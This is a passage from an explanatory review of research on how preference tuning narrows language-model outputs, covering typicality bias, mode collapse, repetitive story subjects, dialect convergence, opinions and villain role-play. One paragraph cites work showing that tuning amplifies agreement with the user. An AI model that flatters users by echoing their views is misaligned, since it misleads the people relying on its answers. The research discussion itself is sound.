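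Researchers also disagree about how badly a majority-seeking model serves its users. Earlier work showed that when users' preferences differ, average user satisfaction under RLHF can fall exponentially far below the best achievable level. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* argues that this happens when the answers in the preference data come from a different distribution than the starting model's, and is not inherent to RLHF. Even if that is right, average satisfaction can be high while a small group never gets the answer it prefers.

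### A preference for familiar text

The examples so far required a majority of judges to prefer one answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that tuning narrows a model's outputs even when the answers are equally good, because judges favour the more familiar one. They call this *typicality bias*. Their hypothesis draws on findings from psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

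Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, and log π₀(y), its log-probability under a base model, is a proxy for familiarity. The weight α measures the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

To test whether α is above zero, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in familiarity to one above it raised an answer's predicted chance of being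 rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. The result held, with slightly lower estimates of α, when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically.

Four other preference datasets showed the same tendency. Five smaller base models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. Length has an effect of similar size. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites a finding that judges chose the longer answer in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs across open datasets, and that this mild imbalance became a strong link between length and reward in reward models trained on such data.

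Good evidence links familiarity to ratings, but it does not establish that the link is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and organisation, and clear prose may be both easier to predict and more helpful. Length could also contribute, because the opening tokens of a text are often the hardest to predict and weigh more heavily in a short text's average. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) encountered this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they scored stories without the preceding writing prompt, and a one-word story, "Silence", came out as extremely unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues measured probabilities given the prompt but did not adjust for length.

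A reward model will learn the link whatever its cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for answers that agree with the user. If judges favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds, the learned reward favours it too, and tuning amplifies agreement.

To see what typicality bias does, substitute the biased reward into the solution. The term α log π₀(y), divided by β and exponentiated, becomes π₀(y)^(α/β). The solution already contains one factor of π₀(y), so the result is

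π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant, so tuning raises the starting probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. This resembles sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers rather than to each token in turn.

Suppose three equally good answers have starting probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and assume γ = 5. Raising each probability to the fifth power gives 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, which rescale to about 92, 7 and 1 per cent. The most common answer becomes much more likely, although no judge thought it was better than the others.

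Rare answers lose the largest fraction of their probability. Suppose a dialect version of an answer starts with a probability of 1 per cent and a single standard version has the other 99. At γ = 3, the dialect version's probability falls to about one in a million. The size of the fall depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If there were a hundred versions with 1 per cent each, nothing would change.

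A voice also loses probability if it has many possible wordings, because each text's probability is raised to the power γ separately. Suppose two voices each start with half the probability. One has two stock phrasings at 25 per cent each, and the other has ten phrasings at 5 per cent each. At γ = 3, the voice with the stock phrasings gets 96 per cent of the probability after tuning. Such tuning would favour formulaic voices over inventive ones, even when both are equally common to begin with.

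A better answer can overcome the bias, but only if a large majority of judges prefer it on merit. At β = 0.1 and without typicality bias, an answer with a starting probability of 1 per cent becomes as likely as a rival that starts at 99 per cent if 61 per cent of judges prefer it. With α = 0.2, which makes γ = 3, it becomes as likely only if 80 per cent would prefer it on merit alone.

### The target and the path towards it

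Researchers disagree about whether the collapse comes from the objective itself or from how models are optimised for it. A common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), which penalises a model heavily for giving answers that π* makes very unlikely, but only lightly for leaving out answers that π* makes likely. A model that can't match every peak of π* may therefore concentrate on one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that this tendency causes models to stop exploring after they find one successful solution.

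GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, disagree. Language models are flexible enough to match a distribution with many peaks, whichever direction of the divergence is used. The trouble, they argue, is that π* usually has only one high peak, so a better training algorithm would only reach a narrow distribution more reliably. Their argument rests on the odds between any two answers under π*:

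log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π₀(A)/π₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

If two answers start out equally likely, a small difference in reward can determine which one the tuned model gives almost every time. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If two answers earn the same reward, as when a program marks every correct answer 1, the odds between them at the optimum are the same as in the starting model. Changing β does not affect these odds, so weakening the penalty does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

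If answers differ in both reward and initial probability, β, which sets the strength of the penalty, decides which one wins. In a simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a common answer a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1.0. The common answer won at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10, consistent with the formula's prediction that the favourite would change at β ≈ 0.13. As the penalty weakens, the favourite therefore shifts from the answer that was already common to the one with the highest reward. Outputs stay varied only when β is in between, or when the good answers are nearly equal in both reward and initial probability.

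They also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to print either "1" or "2", with the same reward for each. All but one of the standard runs ended up printing only one number, usually "1", which the starting model already favoured. They then changed the rewards so that the optimum was to print both numbers equally often. Many runs then printed both about equally often, which is good evidence that the target matters.

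However, the target does not fully explain the standard runs. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting odds, so it cannot explain a run that settled on "2". Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path of training. An answer that a model gives more often also gets reinforced more often. For an idealised model trained only to maximise reward, they show that the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

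d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50 and 30 per cent, and wrong answers make up the remaining 20. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both correct answers. The product is 0.10 for the more common answer and 0.06 for the other, so the gap between them widens although they are equally good. A lucky early lead can grow in the same way, which might explain why a run ends up on "2".

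Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective, but their equation does not show this for equally good answers. As the wrong answers disappear, every a approaches zero and the gap stops growing. Any further collapse would have to come from random variation in what the model samples. Sinha and colleagues also note that a KL penalty counteracts collapse, so the effect is strongest where the penalty is weak or absent, as in the final stage of Olmo 3's training.

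### How well the formula describes real training

The formula describes the end point of training, but developers usually stop training well before that point. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early can't fully remove the bias because training still moves the model towards a biased target. They are right about the direction, but the model may not move far. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests with a reward model and two standard reinforcement learning methods. The average distance in meaning between answers fell by about an eighth. The number of clearly different kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, and both changes were smaller than the margin of error.

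Xiao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the optimum explains only part of the mismatch between a tuned model and the preferences in its reward model. They measured this mismatch as KL divergence, which after standard RLHF was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. With a modified penalty, designed so that the optimum would match the preferences exactly, the divergence fell to 1.57 and 0.68, so more than half of it remained. Either training stopped far from the optimum, or the practical version of their method departed from the theory.

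Zhang and colleagues estimated typicality bias (α = 0.57) from the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of L tokens, the average is the total divided by L, so the matching exponent is γ = 1 + α/(Lβ). With 200 tokens and β = 0.1, γ is only about 1.03, compared with 6.7 if α is inserted without correcting for length.

Even an exponent this small can matter, because the probabilities of whole texts differ enormously. If one 200-token answer averages 0.5 more log-probability per token than another, the bias multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 17. How much variety this removes depends on how many texts of each kind the model could write. The exponents of 3 and 5 in the examples illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real model.

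Zhang and colleagues also simplify by using one model both as the standard of familiarity and as the starting point for tuning. In practice, tuning usually starts from the SFT model, so the formula can explain only the loss of variety that preference tuning causes after SFT.

If typicality bias were the main force in preference tuning, models should write more predictable text after DPO than after SFT. Nik Khah and Bahreini's data allow a rough check. They collected 1,389 very short stories from successive versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, and used each family's base model to measure how predictable the other family's stories were. Compared with the base model's stories, OLMo 2's were 9.2 per cent less surprising per token after SFT and 7.0 per cent less surprising after DPO. For Zephyr, the figures were 24.9 and 24.0 per cent. SFT made the stories more predictable,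 and DPO did not add to this. The result gives the theory no support for these two models, but it doesn't rule out typicality bias, since DPO also changes the content of stories in ways that could offset it.

Raising probabilities to a power never changes which of several equally good answers is most common, so sharpening alone cannot explain Janus's finding that the ranking of random numbers by probability changed in text-davinci-002. However, OpenAI tuned that model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than preference optimisation, so the example does not refute the formula.

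Preference training can also collapse for reasons outside the formula. *ECHO* (2026) traces one such failure, in experiments on 17 families of base models, to a shift in the model's internal state just before it chooses a token. The shift is the same at every position and for both chosen and rejected answers, so the training loss, which depends on the difference between the two, barely penalises it. If the shift grows large enough, a single token becomes more likely than the words that would normally come next, and the model's vocabulary collapses. The result is broken text, unlike the good but repetitive text produced by the collapse that the formula describes. The model can still rank answers well at that point. Across runs, better ranking accuracy went with lower scores from an outside judge, with a correlation of −0.78.

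### Whether model judges share the bias

Models now make many of the choices in preference data, and some evidence suggests that they favour familiar text too. GPT-4 labelled one of the four additional datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, and its choices also leaned towards the more probable answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which model judges gave easily predicted text higher scores than human raters did, and another study in which a model judging creative writing preferred the typical AI style to the less predictable style of human stories.

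Reward models may specifically favour text typical of certain language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they give higher scores to text that is unusually probable under one language model compared with others. The results suggested a bias towards text typical of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose answers are common in public preference datasets. A reward model with this bias would favour the style of familiar assistants, which is not the same as ordinary human writing.

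Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes a model prefer more predictable text. Each version of OLMo 2 and Zephyr judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family, and the researchers measured how its choices varied with the stories' predictability, holding length constant. When asked which story was better, the trained judges barely differed from their base models, with an estimated shift towards the more predictable story of less than one percentage point for every trained judge. Because the study used only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out a shift of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 points on pairs that differed widely in predictability. OLMo 2 slightly favoured predictable stories even before post-training, but Zephyr did not.

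The wording of the question had a larger effect. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could tell a story from a copy with its words in random order. When asked which was better, every judge preferred the real story at least 88 per cent of the time. When asked which was more creative, both base models still did well, but every trained judge failed. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87 per cent of the time. A developer who used such a judge to reward creativity could reward incoherent text.

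These results cover two small models, and larger judges may behave differently. They also don't show whether a judge would prefer the more predictable of two equally good stories, because the paired stories came from different stages of training and differed in more than predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build better pairs by raising the temperature and selecting unusual stories, but several of the less predictable stories contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Judges who choose predictable text may often be choosing the more coherent text, and the same could be true of the people who rated answers for HelpSteer.

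## What tuned models write by default

Comparisons with human text show that tuned models move towards a common standard in dialect and prose style, but often settle on story subjects that few people write about. If tuning only sharpened a model's existing distribution, the model would tend to write what people most often write, which fits the findings on dialect and style but not those on story subjects.

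### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The prompts asked only for a story. Hamilton and Mimno extracted character names, settings and professions, then used a statistical cut-off to find the small set of words that dominated.

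At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. The words were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories. Claude titled 56 per cent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

People rarely write such stories. In a collection of 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 0.09 per cent contained the word "lighthouse". Forum members were answering specific prompts, so their stories are not a perfect comparison, but the words are also rare in published novels and in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

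| Word | Model stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in Olmo 3's public post-training data. Only about 3.8 per cent of the 78,958 stories in it used any of the eleven words, and that figure includes stories that only mention a mayor or a baker. The share was 3.0 per cent in the SFT data, 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the other stories were fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some contained crude humour or adult material.

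Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave the lighthouse stories as the safest to imitate. They leave this conjecture to future work, and other explanations fit the same data.

The 3.8 per cent may be the wrong comparison. A request for fan fiction about a particular character gives a writer little reason to include a lighthouse keeper, whereas "Write a story" leaves the subject open. The lighthouse stories in the training data clustered in topics of generic fiction, so they could make up much more than 3.8 per cent of the answers to open prompts. They could also be the most common single kind of story without being common overall, if the other stories covered thousands of different subjects. Preference tuning could then increase their lead over other kinds of story, through typicality bias or any other small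 advantage.

The higher density of lighthouse mentions in the preference data does not prove that preference tuning is responsible. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses equally often, the pairs did not directly train the model to favour them. Other language models wrote the answers in Olmo 3's preference data, so Olmo may have reproduced a tendency those models already had.

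These stories are only partly "mainstream". Most readers would recognise their gentle, old-fashioned world of villages and clockmakers, and they are unlikely to offend anyone. But a model that reproduced the most common subjects of human fiction would very rarely write about lighthouses.

### How alike different models are

Lighthouses recurred in all four models' stories, but the characters' names mostly differed. "Elias" occurred 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories and 9 times in Claude's. "Mara" was almost as frequent in GPT's stories but nearly absent from Gemini's, and "Elara" appeared mainly in Olmo's.

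*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found the same pattern in 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages, though the most common names varied by model and language. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, as they would if a model chose evenly among about 14 names. When the prompt banned the usual names, the models repeated new ones, so the repetition does not depend on any particular name. The share of names that appear in civil registries also fell by more than half under the ban, because the models turned to invented names.

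Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied similarity between models on a wider range of requests. They examined more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real users, such as requests for slogans and product descriptions. In 79 per cent of cases, the embeddings of one model's answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

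Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause because most developers keep their training data private. They suggest that developers may use overlapping data sources or train on text from one another's models.

These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same prompt would be if their ideas differed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated this using pairs of such answers, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.71 between two models is weak evidence that their answers express the same ideas.

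Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8, so some excess similarity remained. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

Counting ideas directly gives a clearer result for the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible groups of answers, "time is a river" and a smaller group around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 new answers from 15 models, and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from models in the original study. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent of those 2,150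 answers, so one metaphor dominated rather than two. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so the example exaggerates the problem.

"Mainstream" is a good description of the comparison of time to a river, which people have made since antiquity. A crowd of human writers might choose it nearly as often as the models do, but nobody has yet tested this properly. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

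### Emotion and style in fiction

A story can be conventional in how it unfolds as well as in its subject. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, studied this by giving a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the first 40, 60, 80 or 90 per cent of a human story and asking for the rest. They did this with the base model and with the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), from writing workshops in which people responded to prompts (230) and from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site (100).

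They measured each continuation's movement between topics, emotion, and prose style. For movement between topics, they calculated the distance in meaning from each sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A high value means that the text stays on one subject and then jumps to another, while a low value means that it moves in even steps. They used a classifier to label the emotion of each sentence, and compared the prose using an encoder built to detect style rather than content. The table shows results for the *New Yorker* stories.

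| | Human | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variance in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Distance in style from the human text | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

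The finished model wrote calmer, more even prose than the human authors. The base model also imitated them poorly, because it filled the stories with conflict and its style varied six times as much as theirs. One could therefore see post-training as editing that removes excess.

Li and colleagues reject this reading, partly because they say the finished model was further from human levels of emotion than the base model. Their figures do not support that. The base model's share of conflict was 27 percentage points above the human level, while the finished model's was about 12 points below it. The finished model was also closer to the human levels of surprise and curiosity, and about equally far off on neutral sentences. In one of three other model families, tuning lowered Qwen2.5-32B's combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from 68 to 39 per cent, close to the human 41 per cent.

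The evidence on style is stronger. Human *New Yorker* stories differed markedly from the workshop and StoryStar stories, with a distance of up to 0.61 between sources. The finished model's continuations of the same stories were at most 0.01 apart. The model was given at least 40 per cent of each story, yet it continued literary and amateur fiction in nearly the same style. That style, which can fairly be called "mainstream", overlapped with the amateur fiction on the two main dimensions of variation and was far from *The New Yorker*.

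Preference tuning caused much of this narrowing. When the model continued the same opening five times, its variance in style was 83 per cent of the base model's after SFT, but only about 40 per cent after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues compared smaller Olmo 3 models and found that SFT caused most of the loss of diversity in stories, but their main measure compared meanings. Preference tuning may narrow style more than such a measure can detect. The SFT figure is less certain than the DPO figure because the base model received only the story's opening, while the tuned versions also received an instruction in chat format.

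### Answering in the user's dialect

Dialect allows a more exact test, because researchers can write the same request in two varieties and compare the replies. Kou, Li and colleagues did this for ten families of open models with public intermediate versions in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026). They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and rewrote each in British, Australian, African American, Singaporean and Appalachian English and in Nigerian Pidgin. They also made informal and formal versions in Standard English.

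For each text they calculated a density D, the share of places where a feature of the variety could occur and did. Their convergence ratio is

[D(replies to the dialect request) − D(replies to its standard version)] / [D(dialect request) − D(standard version)]

A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the dialect made no difference to the replies. For instance, suppose a dialect request uses "y'all" and similar forms in 50 per cent of the possible places, and its replies use them in 5 per cent. If the standard request and its replies never use them, the ratio is 0.10. Many replies have few places where spelling could differ, so for spelling Kou and colleagues counted occurrences per 100 words instead. They ignored phrases that a reply copied from the request.

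The table shows the ratios for OLMo-2-7B. A base model has no natural chat format, so Kou and colleagues presented the requests to it in several formats. The table includes two of these, the chat format of the tuned versions and a plain transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

| Feature of the request | Base, chat format | Base, transcript | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
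| British spelling | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Informal register | 0.413 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| African American English, rewritten requests | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| African American English, real tweets | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

The fall in British spelling is reliable because the base model's ratio was similar in both formats. The apparent drop in informality from 0.413 to 0.009 is unreliable because the base model hardly matched informal users in the transcript format. Comparing the SFT and DPO versions avoids this problem, since both use the same chat format. After DPO, models matched informal register less in all ten families and British spelling less in nine. Formal users were an exception, as OLMo-2-7B still matched them at 0.141 after DPO.

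Kou and colleagues conclude that base models reproduced dialect grammar only weakly to begin with. This holds for their requests, which they rewrote from standard text using grammatical rules and word lists. The base model responded differently to 225 tweets that people wrote in African American English. In chat format, it matched them at a ratio of 0.150, about as much as it matched British spelling, and almost none of this matching remained after SFT. In transcript format, the ratio was again near zero, so how far the base model matches real dialect depends heavily on the prompt format.

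The default is therefore Standard English, with American spelling increasingly replacing British. Five deployed chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered African American English almost entirely in Standard English, with ratios of at most 0.009. They kept more British spelling than the open models did, with ratios of 0.089 to 0.207. They answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, with ratios of 0.116 to 0.502, possibly because many linguists class it as a separate language and chatbots usually reply in the user's language.

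The tuned models could still produce dialect when a prompt named it. When asked to reply in African American English, OLMo-2-7B after DPO used the dialect's features at 57 per cent of the rate in authentic text, compared with 1 per cent by default. Tülu 3 8B reached 59 per cent and OLMo-3-7B 41 per cent. For Singaporean English, the three models reached between 25 and 39 per cent. A vaguer instruction to match the user's style raised OLMo-2-7B's ratio for British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104, but raised its ratio for African American English only from 0.001 to 0.003. These rates measure how often a model uses the features, not how well it uses them. Kou and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking a chatbot to imitate a dialect increased stereotyping.

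### Unequal changes behind uniform replies

Training may have changed two models differently even if both always answer in Standard English. Kou and colleagues looked for such differences in the probabilities a model assigns to fixed replies. They prepared two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how much a training stage raised the log-probability per token of the first relative to the second. They then subtracted the same quantity for a user who wrote in Standard English. The result, which they call the matching bonus, is positive if training moved the model towards matching speakers of that variety in particular.

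In OLMo-2-7B, DPO produced a bonus of −0.018 for African American English and one indistinguishable from zero (0.002) for British spelling. Across the ten families, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American and Singaporean English by an average of 0.020 per token, after adjustment for length and for how probable each reply was beforehand. Over a 100-token reply, that difference multiplies the relative odds by about seven. The difference was positive in every family. In most, it arose because DPO discouraged African American English and had little effect on matching British spelling.

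The result needs caution because Kou and colleagues chose this test after registering their plans, and their planned analysis gave a clear effect in only two families. Without the adjustment, the largest OLMo 2 model showed the opposite pattern. The test also compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so it cannot establish that social prestige is the reason for the result. The pattern is not specific to preference tuning either, since SFT produced a larger unadjusted difference in two of the OLMo 2 models.

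The models probably learned to avoid dialect from a general preference for standard prose rather than from direct judgments of dialect. Automatic detectors found dialect features in only 0.81 per cent of the prompts in OLMo-2-7B's preference data. Many of those were probably false alarms, because people who checked 18 detections in real chat requests confirmed only three. On the prompts flagged for African American English, the chosen and rejected replies contained almost the same amount of it.

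### Training a model to match its user

Kou and colleagues tested whether preference data could make a model answer people in their own dialect. They repeated DPO on OLMo-2-1B with extra pairs in which the chosen reply was in African American or Singaporean English and the rejected reply was the same text in Standard English. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs made no detectable difference to dialect features that the pairs did not contain. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the convergence ratio on those features rose by 0.043, but the model also began to use dialect with people who wrote in Standard English, at 0.56 features per 100 words.

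Kou and colleagues then designed *calibrated accommodation pairs* to teach the model how much dialect to use. In half of these pairs, the preferred reply uses about as much dialect as the user's request, and the rejected reply is in Standard English. In a quarter, the preferred reply is the same moderate one, but the rejected reply has dialect in every sentence. In the remaining quarter, the user writes in Standard English, the preferred reply is also in Standard English, and the rejected reply is full of dialect.

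When these pairs again made up a third of the data, the ratio rose by 0.173, with no detectable increase in dialect in replies to users of Standard English. The gain depended on the preference contrast. When Kou and colleagues instead used SFT to train the model on the moderate replies before ordinary preference tuning, the ratio did not change.

Preference tuning can teach a small model to match dialect, but so far not accurately. The method missed three of the five targets set in advance. Replies in African American English used the trained dialect features only 17 per cent as much as the requests did, and a user who explicitly asked for Standard English still got some dialect. Applying the method to a larger model, Qwen3-8B, raised the ratio by only 0.017.

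### Opinions

Opinions are harder to assess because most studies measure how much a model's answers vary, not which views remain after tuning. Karouzos and colleagues, for instance, could not tell which perspectives on contested values Olmo 3 had lost.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares how well base and post-trained models represent public opinion. Post-trained models were better at stating what share of people hold each view, while base models were better at generating answers as varied as the population's. A tuned model can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many people hold a view while rarely expressing that view. The paper attributes this to a single assistant persona replacing the base model's many voices, but does not identify which stage of post-training is responsible.

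*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that used deliberately one-sided training to separate two effects. The model's default answers collapsed onto one perspective, and the model became less able to adopt other perspectives when the prompt called for them. Both effects appeared with SFT, RLHF and DPO. The collapse in default answers can be subtle, because a model can express a perspective through which views it mentions. The experimenters supplied the one-sided signal, so the result shows how training can narrow opinions, but not which opinions are favoured by the ordinary training of deployed models, which learn from many objectives at once.

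The surviving opinions are not necessarily mainstream. A model can give uniform answers without expressing the majority's view, for example by answering every contested question with the statement that people disagree. Similarly, text-davinci-002's stock reply about whether bugs are real avoided the question instead of giving the popular answer.

### Villains

Asking a model to play a fictional villain tests whether it can speak for someone whose values it is trained not to display. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked 18 versions of leading chatbots to play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt described the character and the scene and told the model to perform as an expert actor. Other language models listed the inconsistencies in each performance and rated their severity. Each score started at 5 and fell by half a point for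 each point of severity, with small adjustments for the worst inconsistency and for length.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Nearly three-quarters of the drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, so the models seem to have difficulty with selfish characters even when those characters aren't malicious. They often replaced scheming with open anger. In one scene, two manipulative fantasy rulers are supposed to test each other's weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations.

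Yi and colleagues attribute models' difficulty with villains to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. This is plausible, but they tested no base models, so they cannot show that the difficulty arose in post-training. Villains made up only 2.6 per cent of the characters in the collection they drew their test from. If villains are also rare in training data, models may have had fewer chances to learn how they speak. The judges were also language models, and may have been worse at recognising a convincing villain.

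The detailed results only partly support the safety explanation. Models lost more points on average for negative traits than for positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But among villains, they lost 3.74 points for "loyal", more than for "manipulative" (3.39) or "cruel" (3.33). Yi and colleagues cite the Claude models in particular as examples of strong safety training harming performance, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest scores for villains.

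In Li and colleagues' stories, the share of sentences expressing conflict fell from 47 per cent in the base model to 7.5 per cent in the finished one, which provides some independent support for a change during post-training. However, this measures the mood of the prose, and a manipulative character may express little open conflict. "Mainstream" describes the default poorly here, since selfish and scheming characters are common in popular fiction. In Yi and colleagues' full collection, egoists and villains together made up 30 per cent of the characters.

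## What pretraining data contains from small communities

A model cannot learn a voice that is missing from its training data. Small communities write relatively little, and developers discard most of the web text they collect before pretraining begins, so some of a finished model's narrowness may arise before post-training. Researchers have measured the losses at separate steps and in different corpora, so multiplying their figures together would not give the loss for any real community.

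### Text that crawlers never collect

Many communities write in places that the public cannot read, such as group chats and members-only forums. In *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026) studied an invite-only hacking forum where about 34,000 people had written 1.1 million posts over 18 years. They collected the posts by running a covert crawler that imitated a human reader for about a year and a half, but had to leave out a sub-forum open only to the most privileged members. An ordinary web crawler would miss the whole forum because reading it requires an invitation. Private groups that aren't criminal, such as support groups, are just as closed to crawlers.

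The owner of a public site can also ask crawlers to avoid certain pages by publishing a file called robots.txt, though compliance is voluntary. Ettinger and colleagues obeyed these files and did not bypass paywalls when they gathered academic papers for Olmo 3. Longpre and colleagues estimated in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that, within a year, new restrictions had closed off at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used web corpus from 2019, and at least 28 per cent of its most actively maintained sources. A community on a large platform has little say over such restrictions, because the platform's owner sets them for every group on the site.

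Some developers also exclude text because of its licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus limited to public-domain and openly licensed text. Few forum posts carry an open licence, so such a corpus probably leaves out most forums, including public ones.

Every corpus also has an end date. Olmo 3's web pages stop at 31 December 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. Its pretraining data therefore contains no slang that a community invented in 2025, even if the words are now common. This matters most for communities whose vocabulary changes quickly, which Mischinger and colleagues report is true of underground forums.

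### From web pages to a training corpus

Developers discard nearly all the pages that crawlers do collect. The table tracks the web pages in Olmo 3's data, which came from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public web archive.

| Stage | Documents left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected pages | 252.6 billion | |
| After rules for spam, form and language | 38.7 billion | 15% |
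| After removal of duplicates | 9.7 billion | 25% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | 33% |

Only about 1.2 per cent of the documents remain, but less distinct writing was lost than this suggests. The snapshots contain many copies of the same pages, and the English-only corpus excludes everything in other languages. A small forum loses little when duplicates are removed, since one copy of each page stays.

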